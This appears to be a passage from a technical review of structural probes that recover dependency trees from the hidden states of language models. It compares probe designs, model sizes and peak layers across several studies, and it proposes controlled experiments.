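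The geometric probe keeps the structural probe's assumptions. Let d be the predicted distance between the top two items, with depths r₁ for the top item and r₂ for the one below it, and let σ be the function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. Then

P(next word) = σ((d − τ)/β)

P(top item is head) = (1 − P(next word)) · σ((r₂ − r₁)/β)

The threshold τ determines how close two words must be before a link becomes likely, and β controls how sharply the probabilities change. With invented values of τ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, a distance of 1 gives a 27% chance of taking in another word, and a distance of 3 gives 95%. The formula for the head follows the paper's description, in which the deeper word is the dependent. The paper's printed equations swap r₁ and r₂, so anyone reimplementing the probe should check the sign.

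The perceptron probe replaces the geometry with a three-layer neural network, which takes the hidden states of the top two items on the stack and outputs a probability for each step. The no-stack probe also drops the stack, and instead combines a record of past steps with attention over all the hidden states so far. Eisape and colleagues trained the first two probes on the smallest GPT-2 and on GPT-2 XL, but trained the no-stack probe only on the smallest because their computing resources were limited.

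Eisape and colleagues compared the probes on perplexity and UAS. Perplexity measures how well a probe predicts each correct step given the correct previous steps. For UAS, the probe had to parse the whole sentence itself, keeping the ten most probable partial parses after each word. The perceptron probe beat the geometric one. The no-stack probe had the best perplexity but a lower UAS than the perceptron. They infer that GPT-2's parsing may be best described as based on a stack, but not necessarily on geometry.

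The evidence for a stack in GPT-2 is weaker than this suggests. In the perceptron probe, the parser maintains the stack and selects the two words to compare, while GPT-2 supplies only their vectors. The higher UAS shows that a stack helps a parser use those vectors, but GPT-2 itself may keep nothing like a stack. The perceptron may also outperform the geometric probe because a three-layer network can learn more of the task from the treebank than a linear map can. Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's own contribution remains a possible confound, and that a different set of parser steps might suit the models better.

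*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) later applied the perceptron probe to Pythia-70m, a small causal model, and measured UAS and UUAS by layer. The UUAS scores allow a comparison with a structural probe on the same model and treebank.

### From parse states to the next word

Eisape and colleagues next checked whether the probes agreed with GPT-2's predictions. They used sentences like the one about the band, with continuations that fit only one parse, only the other, both, or neither. They also replaced verbs such as "left", which can take an object, with verbs such as "performed", which they treated as never taking one. After "performed", "the party" must be the subject of a new clause.

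Both sizes of GPT-2 gave "went on" a lower probability after "left" than after "performed", as expected if they had parsed "the party" as the object of "left". The perceptron probe was also more likely to link the verb to the noun when the verb was "left". Unexpectedly, the choice of verb made no difference to the probability the models gave the continuation in which "the party" was the object. In a separate test, all three probes gave a parse a lower probability when the rest of the sentence contradicted it, and the effect was largest for the perceptron.

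Agreement of this kind could arise even if GPT-2 never used the information that the probe reads. Eisape and colleagues therefore changed the hidden states directly. They moved each vector h by small steps in the direction that most increased the probe's probability for a chosen parser step a:

ĥ = h + ε ∇ₕ P(a | h)

They then ran GPT-2 onward from the altered vectors and measured the probability of each continuation. With the perceptron probe, pushing the vectors towards either parse made the matching continuation more probable in both models. The largest effect came at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where continuations such as "went on" became about 8 times as probable on average. The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but the unit is probably a mistake, since a factor of 8 is 3 bits and 3 nats would be a factor of about 20.

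The researchers describe the effects as small in absolute terms, and they got them from separate versions of the probes trained with 40% of the model's vector entries randomly switched off. More importantly for structural probes, altering the vectors with the geometric probe did not change GPT-2's predictions in the expected way. The directions in which distances match the tree may therefore not be the ones GPT-2 uses to choose the next word.

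### Separating the mask from everything else

The cleanest comparison would use two models that differ only in the mask, as Madureira and colleagues recommend, and the Ettin pairs come close. A researcher can also change how much context a single trained model can use. A limited search found no study that fitted a structural probe before and after such a change, so the designs below are proposals based on methods from other tasks.

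Running BERT on only words 1 to i and keeping the last vector gives a vector for word i that later words cannot affect. A sentence of n words needs n runs. If a new probe trained on these vectors scored close to the GPT-2 probe, GPT-2's lack of access to later words would be a plausible reason for BERT's lead.

This differs from a causal mask. When BERT processes "The old man", its vector for "The" already reflects "man", and the vector for "man" can draw on that earlier vector. BERT also learned from complete passages, so some of the drop could come from the unusual input, as Madureira and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou and colleagues addressed this problem by filling the rest of the sentence with mask tokens, the placeholders that RoBERTa learned to replace with words. They trained a RoBERTa parser on sentences hidden from a random point onwards, and recomputed the scores of all possible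 links after each new word. But the placeholders reveal the sentence's length, and training on parses teaches the model syntax that it might not have learned from text. For a probing study, it would be better to continue RoBERTa's ordinary training on partly hidden sentences.

If a causal model is given a sentence twice, every word in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) uses a prompt that asks the model to rewrite a sentence, supplies the same sentence as the answer, and takes vectors only from the second copy. The argument about "The old man" doesn't apply to these vectors, because the first copy already contains "the boats" or "sleeps".

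Repetition gives the model more processing as well as more context. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that performance on tasks with one label per token kept improving with each further repetition, although one repetition already makes the whole sentence available. The paper suggests that extra processing per token is the reason. A control could repeat only words 1 to i when extracting the vector for word i. This adds processing without adding later words, so any gain over this control from repeating the whole sentence would be better evidence that the mask has an effect.

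Removing the mask from a causal model requires further training, as in the Ettin conversions. Zhou and colleagues did the reverse for two of their comparison models, adding a causal mask to RoBERTa and training it further to predict the next word. They used these models to predict human reading times, but fitting a structural probe before and after the change would show how much tree structure RoBERTa loses. Training another copy on the same extra text, with no causal mask and RoBERTa's original task, would help separate this loss from the effects of further training.

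**Letting the probe use the next word.** The cheapest option leaves the language model alone and borrows the extra word from Ezquerro and colleagues. The probe receives each word's hidden state together with that of the word after it:

d(i,j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j) + C(h_{i+1} − h_{j+1})‖²

The second matrix, C, doubles the number of parameters, so the same probe should also be fitted to BERT, whose vectors already reflect the next word. If C helped GPT-2 much more than BERT, the missing next word would probably explain part of the gap between the two models.

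Each of these experiments should measure accuracy by type of link as well as overall UUAS. If the mask is responsible, access to later words should help most with noun compounds and other links whose heads come after their dependents. An equal gain on links such as "chases–mouse", where the head comes first, would suggest that the gain comes from extra processing or a larger probe.

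## Whether larger models give better trees, and at which layers

A larger causal model might make better use of earlier words than a smaller one, though it has no more access to later words. So far there is little evidence that larger models give better trees. GPT-J-6B has about fifty times as many parameters as GPT-2-base, yet Vigneaux and colleagues found a peak UUAS only 0.7 points higher. That difference is about 240 of the 33,686 development links, or 3% of the links that GPT-2's probe missed.

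### Comparisons of size

Hewitt and Manning's UUAS rose by 2.7 points from BERT-base to BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters. That is about 1.7 points per doubling in size, compared with about 0.1 points from GPT-2-base to GPT-J. The two BERT models learned from the same text with the same objective, so size is the main difference between them. GPT-2 and GPT-J also differ in training text, in how they represent word position, and in whether attention and feed-forward steps run in sequence or in parallel. Any of these differences could have offset a benefit from size, and the 0.7-point gap between GPT-2-base and GPT-J is small enough to be partly noise.

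Model size might affect which links a probe recovers more than how many it recovers. In Vigneaux and colleagues' regressions, scores fell less steeply with link length in GPT-J than in GPT-2. If the difference is real, GPT-J has a relative advantage on long links, which are uncommon in English and so add little to UUAS. But the two models' coefficients for link length differ by only 0.025, and BERT's has a standard error of 0.030.

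A better test would compare several sizes from one family. Agarwal and colleagues probed 32 models, including four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and four sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 6.9 billion, but did not test whether UUAS rises with size. The Pythia models suit such a test because they share the same training text. The causal models in the Ettin suite suit it too. Comparing them with the suite's matching encoders could also show whether size helps more when a model can attend to the whole sentence, as the BERT and GPT scores might suggest.

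### Newer models and the largest one found

Diego-Simón and colleagues claim that the syntactic code they found becomes more precise in the latest models. Their appendix plots polar-probe performance for models of different families and sizes, but the scores in their main text don't support the claim. BERT-large, from 2018, has a higher LAS than Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023. Mistral-7B, the newer of the two causal models, scores lower than Llama-2-7B.

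The claim could still be true among causal models, but "newer" often means both larger and trained on more text. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) lists the size and training data of 25 language models. Pythia-6.9B was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-3.1-8B on 15 trillion, fifty times as many. Both have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states, so a comparison would use probes of the same size. Agarwal and colleagues fitted probes to both. A higher UUAS for Llama would suggest that newer training methods or more data improve the trees, but it could not separate their effects.

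Gemma-3-27B is the largest model for which a limited search found a structural-probe score. The score comes from *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026), which tested 13 causal models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, using rank-64 probes trained on UD-EWT. The set also includes Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen models, and its newest family is Qwen3, from 2025.

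Chen and Chin report UUAS between 0.56 and 0.67 for 13 causal models. The top of that range is about 11 points below GPT-2-base's score on the Penn Treebank, but the text and annotation scheme are different, so this doesn't mean that newer models encode less syntax. BERT-large is a closer comparison. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that it reaches an LAS of 70.2% on UD-EWT, and its UUAS must be at least that high, because any link that counts towards LAS also counts towards UUAS. That is higher than any of the causal models, the largest of which has about eighty times as many parameters as BERT-large. The comparison is still approximate, because Diego-Simón and colleagues filtered the corpus and used a different probe.

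The range of 11 points is about twice the spread in the five-model comparison by Vigneaux and colleagues. Size may or may not account for it, because the 13 models also differ in family, training data, tokenizer and depth. Any size trend should therefore be checked within Gemma-3 and Qwen3, which each have four sizes in the set.

### Structure that UUAS does not reward

Chen and Chin's main experiment suggests another reason why UUAS might not rise with size. They compared questions such as:

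- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three, "what" is two links from the embedded subject, "him" or "he", so a probe that reproduced tree distances exactly would predict the same distance each time. But for all 13 models, the probe predicted a greater distance in the "think" question than in the "see" question. The median increase across layers with a significant effect ranged from 0.10 in Gemma-3-1B to 0.50 in Gemma-3-27B.

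Chen and Chin attribute the increase to clause boundaries that some theories of grammar recognise but dependency trees don't mark. If they are right, the larger Gemma model represents more of this structure, so its distances differ more from those in the dependency tree. Representing this structure would not raise UUAS and could lower it.

The smallest and largest Gemma models alone don't establish a trend, however. A related effect, on the distance between the embedded subject and its verb, appeared in every model from 1 to 27 billion parameters. When Chen and Chin altered the main verb's hidden state to test the cause, some or all of the expected changes failed to appear in five models, including both the smallest and the largest Gemma. The failures were therefore not limited to small models.

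### Why wider models get larger probes

Comparisons of size have a further problem. Larger models usually have wider hidden states, so at a given rank they also get larger probes:

| Model | Hidden-state width | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-base, BERT-base | 768 | 49,152 | 98,304 | 196,608 |
| BERT-large | 1,024 | 65,536 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 262,144 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
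| Gemma-3-27B | 5,376 | 344,064 | 688,128 | 1,376,256 |

GPT-J's rank-64 probe has 5.3 times as many parameters as GPT-2's. Training selects its 64 directions from a much larger space, which may help the probe find the tree or fit accidental patterns in the training sentences. The true benefit of size is less than 0.7 points if the extra parameters raised GPT-J's score, but could be greater if they caused overfitting. Comparing UUAS on the training and development sentences would help distinguish these two cases.

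To match parameter counts, raising the probe's rank on the narrower model does less harm than lowering it on GPT-J. A rank-12 probe on GPT-J has the same 49,152 parameters as a rank-64 probe on GPT-2-base, but it would not be a fair control because 12 dimensions can, in general, represent a tree exactly only if it has at most 13 words. A rank-256 probe on BERT-large has as many parameters as a rank-64 probe on GPT-J, and a rank-341 probe on GPT-2-base has only 256 fewer. If GPT-2's score hardly changed between ranks 64 and 341, the number of parameters alone would be unlikely to explain GPT-J's lead.

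This still leaves GPT-J's probe with more input dimensions to choose from. To remove that difference, a researcher can shrink GPT-J's hidden states before training the probe:

h̃ = R h

Here R is a fixed matrix with 768 rows and 4,096 columns, chosen without using parse trees. A rank-64 probe on h̃ has 49,152 parameters, the same number as the GPT-2 probe. One way to choose R is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most. If GPT-J kept its lead after this step, the wider input could not explain it. Losing the lead would be harder to interpret, because the analysis might have discarded low-variance directions that contain syntax. Repeating the test with several random choices of R would help.

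The number of components should be fixed in advance, not set by the share of variance they explain. Li and Subramani found that in some models one or two dimensions capture nearly all the variance in the middle layers. A rule such as "keep 95% of the variance" could leave the probe with a single dimension and lose the tree structure.

Another option is to compare models that differ in size but not in width. Agarwal and colleagues fitted probes to T5-large and T5-3B, which both have hidden states of 1,024 dimensions, although T5 is an encoder-decoder, not a causal model. Mixture-of-experts models, which Chen and Chin did not test, could provide the same control for causal models. They send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks, so developers can add parameters without widening the hidden states.

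The scale of the hidden states differs between models, which can also affect how well a probe trains. Chen and Chin standardised the hidden states before fitting their probes. This puts the hidden states of every model on a similar scale, so the same learning rate is more likely to suit them all. It doesn't change which distances a probe can represent, because the matrix B can undo a fixed rescaling of each dimension.

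### How many dimensions the tree needs

Diego-Simón and colleagues varied the rank of their polar probe on Llama-2-7B and found the highest LAS at rank 128. Hewitt and Manning's scores levelled off at a similar rank on ELMo and BERT, whose hidden states are at most a quarter as wide. The number of dimensions needed for the tree therefore does not seem to grow in proportion to the width of the hidden states.

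The two results are not strictly comparable, because the polar probe has to represent the label and direction of each link as well as distances. A structural probe on Llama-2 might need fewer than 128 dimensions.

The drop in LAS at higher ranks must come from training rather than from harmful information in the extra dimensions, because a rank-256 probe can reproduce any rank-128 probe by setting half its rows to zero. Either the larger probe overfitted the small UD-EWT training set, or 30 epochs were not enough for it to converge. The best rank could be higher on a larger treebank.

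Agarwal and colleagues also trained a probe with as many output dimensions as the hidden state, called the orthogonal structural probe. It first rotates the hidden state and then stretches or shrinks each dimension separately:

g(h) = s ⊙ V h

V is a square matrix that training keeps close to a rotation, and s is a vector with one scaling factor per dimension. On a model 4,096 dimensions wide, this probe has sixteen times as many output dimensions as Agarwal and colleagues' rank-256 structural probe. But its scores on BLiMP sentences closely tracked the structural probe's across the models. They conclude that the extra dimensions are not critical for recovering trees.

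This is good evidence that a rank of 256 is high enough, but it doesn't solve the problem of width. Both probes take the whole hidden state as input, so both have more dimensions to use in a larger model.

A replication should therefore try at least ranks 32, 64, 128 and 256 on each model and choose among them using the development set. This need not take long. Chen and Chin trained and evaluated probes at every layer of all 13 models in under two hours on one GPU. Agarwal and colleagues, who used a higher rank and up to 300 epochs, needed up to four days for their largest models.

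### Where the scores peak

Studies often describe the best layer as "in the middle", but the peaks range from less than a third of the way through a model to three quarters:

| Study | Model | Best reading point | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigneaux and colleagues | BERT-base | After attention in layer 8 of 12 | 63% |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | GPT-2-base | After attention in layer 8 of 12 | 63% |
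| Vigneaux and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-base | End of layer 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | ModernBERT-base | After attention in layer 15 of 22 | 66% |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | End of layer 8 of 28 | 29% |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | BERT-large | Layer 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | Layer 16 of 32 | 50% |

The reported positions can't be compared directly across models. Vigneaux and colleagues number GPT-2's best checkpoint 16 and GPT-J's 8, but both are in the eighth layer. In the other study, BERT-large, Llama-2 and Mistral all peak at layer 16, which is two thirds of the way through BERT-large but halfway through the two causal models.

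Causal models don't all build a tree in about the same number of layers, although GPT-2 and GPT-J both seem to need about eight. Llama-2 and Mistral peak eight layers later than GPT-J. Chen and Chin report a plateau in the middle of the network for models with 16 to 62 layers, and the middle of Gemma-3-27B is around layer 31.

Causal models may still tend to peak earlier than encoders. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best layer was in the first half of the network for most of their models, 21 of which are causal. The later layers of causal models may already be shifting from representing the current word to predicting the next one. However, GPT-2-base peaks at the same point as BERT-base.

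The early peak probably doesn't come only from training the probe on distances. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a probe to identify each word's head directly, and its best layer was again in the first half for most models. But they subtracted the word embedding for both probes, which could favour early layers, where the embedding makes up more of the hidden state.

### Reporting the whole curve

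Results from a single layer can be misleading. In T5-3B, Agarwal and colleagues found low UUAS at most layers, but more than 0.7 at layer 13. A study that had chosen one of the low-scoring layers in advance could have concluded that the model encodes little syntax. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* uses only layer 16 of Llama-2, Mistral and BERT-large. That is reasonable because the earlier polar-probe study had searched the layers of the same three models, but it doesn't justify using layer 16 in a model that no one has searched.

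In other models, the scores near the peak are so close that the best layer means little. In GPT-2, normalising the vectors alone moved the peak by one checkpoint. Reporting every layer within one point of the best score would be more informative. Chen and Chin also argue against relying on peaks. In all 13 of their models, the "think" and "expect" questions had their largest effects on the distance from "what" at different layers, so they reported the share of layers at which each effect appeared.

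The way a study builds its word vectors can also change how UUAS varies across layers. In *Derivational Probing*, UUAS for BERT rises until the middle layers and then stays level, whereas in earlier work it falls towards the last layers. The study's vector for each layer is a weighted average of all the layers up to that one. A probe on the last layer can therefore still use what the middle layers contain, so the level scores don't show that the last layer itself encodes the tree.

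Where UUAS falls in the final layers, the model could be losing information about how words are connected while each word's grammatical form remains easy to extract. Li and Subramani, whose preprint also circulated as *Echoes of BERT*, trained classifiers at every layer to predict a word's lemma, or dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked"), and its inflection (such as past tense). For English, a linear classifier's accuracy on lemmas was 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and then declined, for example from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-large. Its accuracy on inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at all layers. The pattern held in models from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B.

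### Instruction tuning and training checkpoints

Li and Subramani's models include six pairs of a base model and a version with further training, such as Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned counterpart. The layer patterns for lemmas and inflection were similar in both versions, which makes a large change in syntax less likely. But trees depend on relations between words, and an instruction-tuned model could encode those differently while encoding each word's form the same way. Chen and Chin tested only base models.

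The closest evidence on trees comes from *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, where fine-tuning with parse trees raised UUAS mainly in the lower and upper layers. The best layer is usually in between, so comparing only peak scores could have missed most of the change. When probing an instruction-tuned model, it is therefore better to compare it with its base model at every layer.

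Copies of a model saved during training would help separate the effects of size and data. Such copies are available for Pythia and for Ettin, by Weller and colleagues. Fitting probes to several model sizes at the same points in training would show whether larger models reach a higher UUAS or only reach the same level after less text. In the second case, fully trained models could score nearly the same, as GPT-2 and GPT-J do, even though size made a difference earlier in training.

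## Choosing among newer probes

A structural probe shows which words are linked, but not which word is the head or what label the link has. Some later probes add this information, and others aim to recover the same links more accurately. The polar probe is the best-tested option for labelled trees from a causal model. Two other designs beat the structural probe on UUAS by several points, but the gain comes from how they train the matrix B, and neither can represent a tree that the structural probe could not.

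### The polar probe

Like the structural probe, the polar probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues uses distance to find which words are linked. It also uses direction to find each link's label and which word is the head. It computes both distance and direction from the vector Bs, where s = h_i − h_j is the difference between two words' hidden states.

One matrix has to do both jobs, so training minimises a joint loss:

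L = L_distance + λ L_angle

The distance part works like the structural probe's loss. The angle part uses only pairs that are truly linked, and compares these links two at a time:

L_angle = average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − y)²

Here s and s′ are the difference vectors of two links, and y is 1 if the links have the same label and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when links with the same label point in the same direction and links with different labels are at right angles. Diego-Simón and colleagues set λ to 10.

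Each label c has a prototype V_c, which is the sum of the vectors Bs of training links with that label. A new link gets the label with the largest |cos(Bs, V_c)|, and the sign of that cosine shows which word is the head.

For example, suppose the prototypes come from subtracting the dependent's vector from the head's. In "The cat chases the mouse", suppose the vector for "cat" minus the vector for "chases" has a cosine of −0.8 with the subject prototype and 0.1 with the object prototype. The predicted label is "subject", and the negative sign makes the second word, "chases", the head. In "The mouse chases the cat", all the tree distances are the same, but the vector for "cat" minus the vector for "chases" should now have a large negative cosine with the object prototype, which makes "cat" the object and "chases" its head.

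On Llama-2-7B, the polar probe adds dependency labels and directions with almost no drop in UUAS from the structural probe. This result is more useful than the LAS comparison. The polar probe's LAS is about 90% higher in relative terms across the layers, but that exaggerates its advantage because the structural probe isn't trained to predict labels.

### A conflict between distance and angle

The match in UUAS is not guaranteed, because the two parts of the loss conflict. Exact tree distances require all links in a sentence to be perpendicular to each other, but the angle loss is lowest when links with the same label point in the same direction.

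If both determiner links in "The cat chases the mouse" have the same direction, the squared distance between the two articles is 2 instead of 4. The spanning tree is still correct, because linked words remain at a squared distance of 1 and all other pairs are at least 2 apart on the same scale.

In "big old dog", however, both adjectives depend on "dog" with the same label. If their links had the same direction and length, both adjectives would be at the same point, and the spanning tree would link them to each other and miss one of the true links. If the two links have equal length, the tree is correct only when the angle between them is greater than 60 degrees. The probe therefore has to compromise between matching the links' directions and recovering the correct tree whenever a head has several dependents with the same label.

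In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem when they extended the probe to semantic relations such as family ties. They did not assign "sibling of" its own direction because one person can have several siblings.

A replication should check UUAS separately for heads with repeated labels. It should also report the distance correlation, which could fall even where UUAS does not.

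### Why raw activations separate labels better than the structural probe

Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured how well direction alone separates the labels, using AUC on 10,000 links from the test set. AUC here is the probability that two links with the same label have more similar directions than two links with different labels, so 50% is chance level.

| Vectors | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95 |
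| Raw activations, no probe | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Polar probe on an untrained model | 50 |

Diego-Simón and colleagues were surprised that raw activations scored higher than the structural probe. They suggest that this happened because words of the same part of speech cluster together in the model's activations. If nouns are in one region and articles in another, the vector from any article to its noun has roughly the same direction.

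This would explain why raw activations score well above chance, but not why the structural probe scores lower. The structural probe's loss depends only on lengths, which is probably the reason. Training does not reward preserving the directions that separate parts of speech, and it may shrink them, because an article and its noun have to end up close together. Exact tree distances also require two links with the same label in the same sentence to be perpendicular, whereas a high AUC requires them to point in similar directions.

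The score on the untrained model suggests that the label directions come from pretraining. But exactly 50% is surprisingly low, because even a model with random weights gives "the" a similar vector wherever it appears, which should make determiner links fairly easy to recognise. The probe may have trained badly on those vectors, so anyone repeating this baseline should check that the probe's training loss falls.

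The polar probe is a good choice when a study needs labels or directions from a causal model. It is less suitable for testing whether distances in the model match the tree, because the angle loss can distort those distances.

### Labels from one word or from two

An earlier probe for labelled trees, DepProbe, gets its labels differently. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, combined the structural probe's matrix B with a second matrix L, which predicts the label of the link between a word and its head from that word's hidden state alone:

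p(label k for word i) = softmax(L h_i)_k

The softmax function turns the scores for all labels into probabilities. DepProbe then builds the tree in three steps:

1. Choose the word with the highest probability of being the root.
2. Repeatedly add the word closest to any word already in the tree, with the link pointing away from the root.
3. Give each added word its most probable label other than "root".

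DepProbe uses about 127,000 parameters on multilingual BERT. Across 13 languages, it averaged 67 UAS and 60 LAS, compared with 91 and 88 for a full parser that also fine-tuned the language model. Kulmizev and colleagues' combination of distance and depth probes, which predicts the direction of dependency edges but not their labels, averaged 3 UAS points more than DepProbe. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute that gap to the combined probe's more complex method of building the tree.

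Taking labels from a single word is a particular disadvantage in a causal model. "Cat" has the same hidden state in "The cat chases the mouse" and "The cat food spilled", so DepProbe must give it the same label in both, although it is a subject in the first and part of a compound in the second. The polar probe uses the difference between the hidden states of both linked words, including the later one, so it can label both links correctly. It has this advantage for any word whose head comes later, though many of those words are easy to label in advance, such as "the", which is nearly always a determiner.

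DepProbe has published results on causal models. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) trained it on both causal and masked language models to see how much it relies on meaning. They took treebank sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian and replaced the content words with other real words that occur in the same syntactic context, such as a noun with the same kinds of dependents. The resulting sentences are mostly grammatical but make no sense.

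Scores fell for both kinds of model, and further for causal models, but most of the performance remained. The drop was larger for finding links than for labelling them. This result strengthens the evidence from Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's nonsense sentences, where GPT-2 also did worst. Split words may explain GPT-2's low score there, but they are a less likely explanation for Arps and colleagues' result, because that study used real words. A probe on a causal model may therefore depend more on word meaning than the same probe on BERT.

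Diego-Simón and colleagues say the polar probe matches DepProbe's performance. But Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested DepProbe on a different language model, so the published scores are not a controlled comparison. Training both probes on one causal model would show whether predicting each label from two words instead of one improves accuracy. Any gain should be largest for words whose head comes later. DepProbe remains useful for comparison with earlier multilingual results.

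### The orthogonal probe

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, derived the orthogonal probe's rotation and scaling factors from the structural probe's matrix. Any matrix B can be written as

B = U D Vᵀ

where U and V are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and D is diagonal. Since U does not change lengths, it drops out of the distance:

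‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = ‖D Vᵀ(h_i − h_j)‖²

Vᵀ is the rotation, and the diagonal of D holds the scaling factors.

A full-rank structural probe can represent exactly the same distances as an orthogonal probe. On BERT-large, the distance correlation was 0.842 for the orthogonal probe and 0.843 for the structural probe. The orthogonal probe makes it easier to see how many directions the tree uses. Most of its scaling factors shrank to almost zero, and 189 of the 1,024 dimensions were enough to keep the correlation at 0.842. With an extra penalty on the number of dimensions, 76 dimensions gave a correlation of 0.835 and 21 gave 0.784. For word depth, a single dimension gave a correlation of 0.822.

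Unlike an ordinary structural probe, the orthogonal form also lets you check whether syntax and word meaning share dimensions. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one shared rotation for several tasks, each with its own scaling factors. One task was to predict distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that "dog" comes under "animal". The dimensions for dependency distance and WordNet distance did not overlap. The syntactic dimensions may still encode other kinds of meaning, since WordNet captures only one.

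Limisiewicz and Mareček also tested for memorisation by training on randomly generated trees. On the training sentences, the structural probe's distance correlation was 0.242 and the orthogonal probe's was 0.220. Both are far below the scores for real trees, so memorisation explains little of the result on BERT-large. The test would be worth repeating on wider causal models, where V is much larger. With 4,096-dimensional hidden states, V has about 16.8 million entries, 64 times as many as a rank-64 structural probe.

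Agarwal and colleagues found that the two probes' scores matched closely across 32 models, as their shared formula predicts. A weak correlation would have suggested a training problem. They trained the orthogonal probe only at the layer where the structural probe had scored best, so the result cannot show whether both probes would score best at the same layer. The orthogonal probe is worth its extra parameters for studying how many directions the tree occupies or whether they overlap with those for another property. For UUAS alone, the structural probe gives nearly the same result with fewer parameters.

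### A parser with the same matrix

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned whether probes need a special training loss at all. They kept the structural probe's distance formula and number of parameters, but trained B with a standard loss from parsing, the structured perceptron. This is the perceptron probe that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell later tested on nonsense sentences. For each sentence, the loss is

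(total predicted distance over the true links) − (total over the minimum spanning tree)

The loss is zero when the true tree is the minimum spanning tree, and positive otherwise. With the invented distances used earlier for "The cat near dogs sleeps", the true tree's links add up to 4.9 and the predicted tree's to 4.2, so the loss is 0.7. The two trees share three links, which cancel out, leaving the difference between cat–sleeps (1.9) and dogs–sleeps (1.2). Training therefore adjusts only the two distances that caused the mistake, whereas the structural probe's loss is spread over all ten pairs of words.

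Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the two losses on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven, and in English it led by 11.1 points. They concluded that the parser is the better tool for syntactic probing.

On distance correlation, by contrast, the structural probe scored higher in all nine languages, in some by a wide margin. This is unsurprising, because the parser only has to place linked words closer together than competing pairs. It could put every linked pair at distance 1 and every other pair at distance 1.1, which would give a perfect tree but would not show whether two unlinked words are 2 or 6 links apart.

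Hall Maudslay and colleagues then recalculated the correlation to remove this disadvantage. They built each probe's spanning tree, counted the links between words in that tree, and compared those counts with the true distances. The average gap between the two probes shrank to just 0.0006, in the parser's favour. So the parser recovers more links, but its trees are no better at reproducing distances across the whole sentence. Its wrong links may fall where they change more of the distances.

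A reviewer objected that building the tree into the parser's training loss makes it impossible to ask whether the probe found trees on its own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe is trained on the same trees, converted into distances. That is a fair reply about supervision, but the two probes test different claims. A good distance correlation is evidence that the model's space is shaped like the whole tree, which is why Hewitt and Manning used distances. The parser's UUAS, when good, shows only that a linear map can bring linked words closer together than competing pairs, but it is more direct evidence of whether trees can be recovered.

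The English gap may differ in size at other layers. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used only the last layer, where the structural probe is weak. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) reports a UUAS of 58.0 for English on that layer in a similar set-up. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues reached 78 at layer 6 of the same model, though with somewhat different data and with punctuation included. The higher score leaves the parser less room to improve.

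The size of the gap on causal models is also unclear. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained both probes on GPT-2, but reported UUAS for one and distance correlation for the other. A direct comparison would require training a probe with each loss at every layer of one causal model, and reporting UUAS and both versions of the distance correlation for each probe.

Development UUAS is a better criterion than loss for choosing the parser's settings, because halving every entry in B divides the loss by four without changing the tree. A matrix of zeros even has a loss of zero. Hall Maudslay and colleagues selected settings by development loss, which may have reduced the parser's performance.

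### The head-word probe

The closest evidence on causal models comes from a third way to train B. Agarwal and colleagues' head-word probe treats parsing as a choice. For each word, the candidates are all the other words in the sentence and an artificial ROOT, and the probe scores each candidate by

d(i,j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖

Training uses cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability of the true head rises. The printed loss uses the distances without a minus sign, so making the nearest word the predicted head requires adding one.

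Because each word picks its own head, the resulting parse is directed and is scored with UAS. The distance between two words is the same in both directions, so the probe has to encode direction in the lengths of the links. In "The cat chases", "cat" must be closer to "chases" than to "The", or it would pick "The" as its head. Likewise, "chases" must be closer to ROOT than to "cat". For a perfect parse, links must get shorter towards the root, so the probe's space cannot match tree distances, in which every link has length 1.

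Across the 32 models, the head-word probe's UAS on BLiMP had a moderate positive correlation with the structural probe's UUAS. Models that rank high with one probe often rank high with the other, but the order can change, so a ranking that holds for only one probe is weak evidence about the models.

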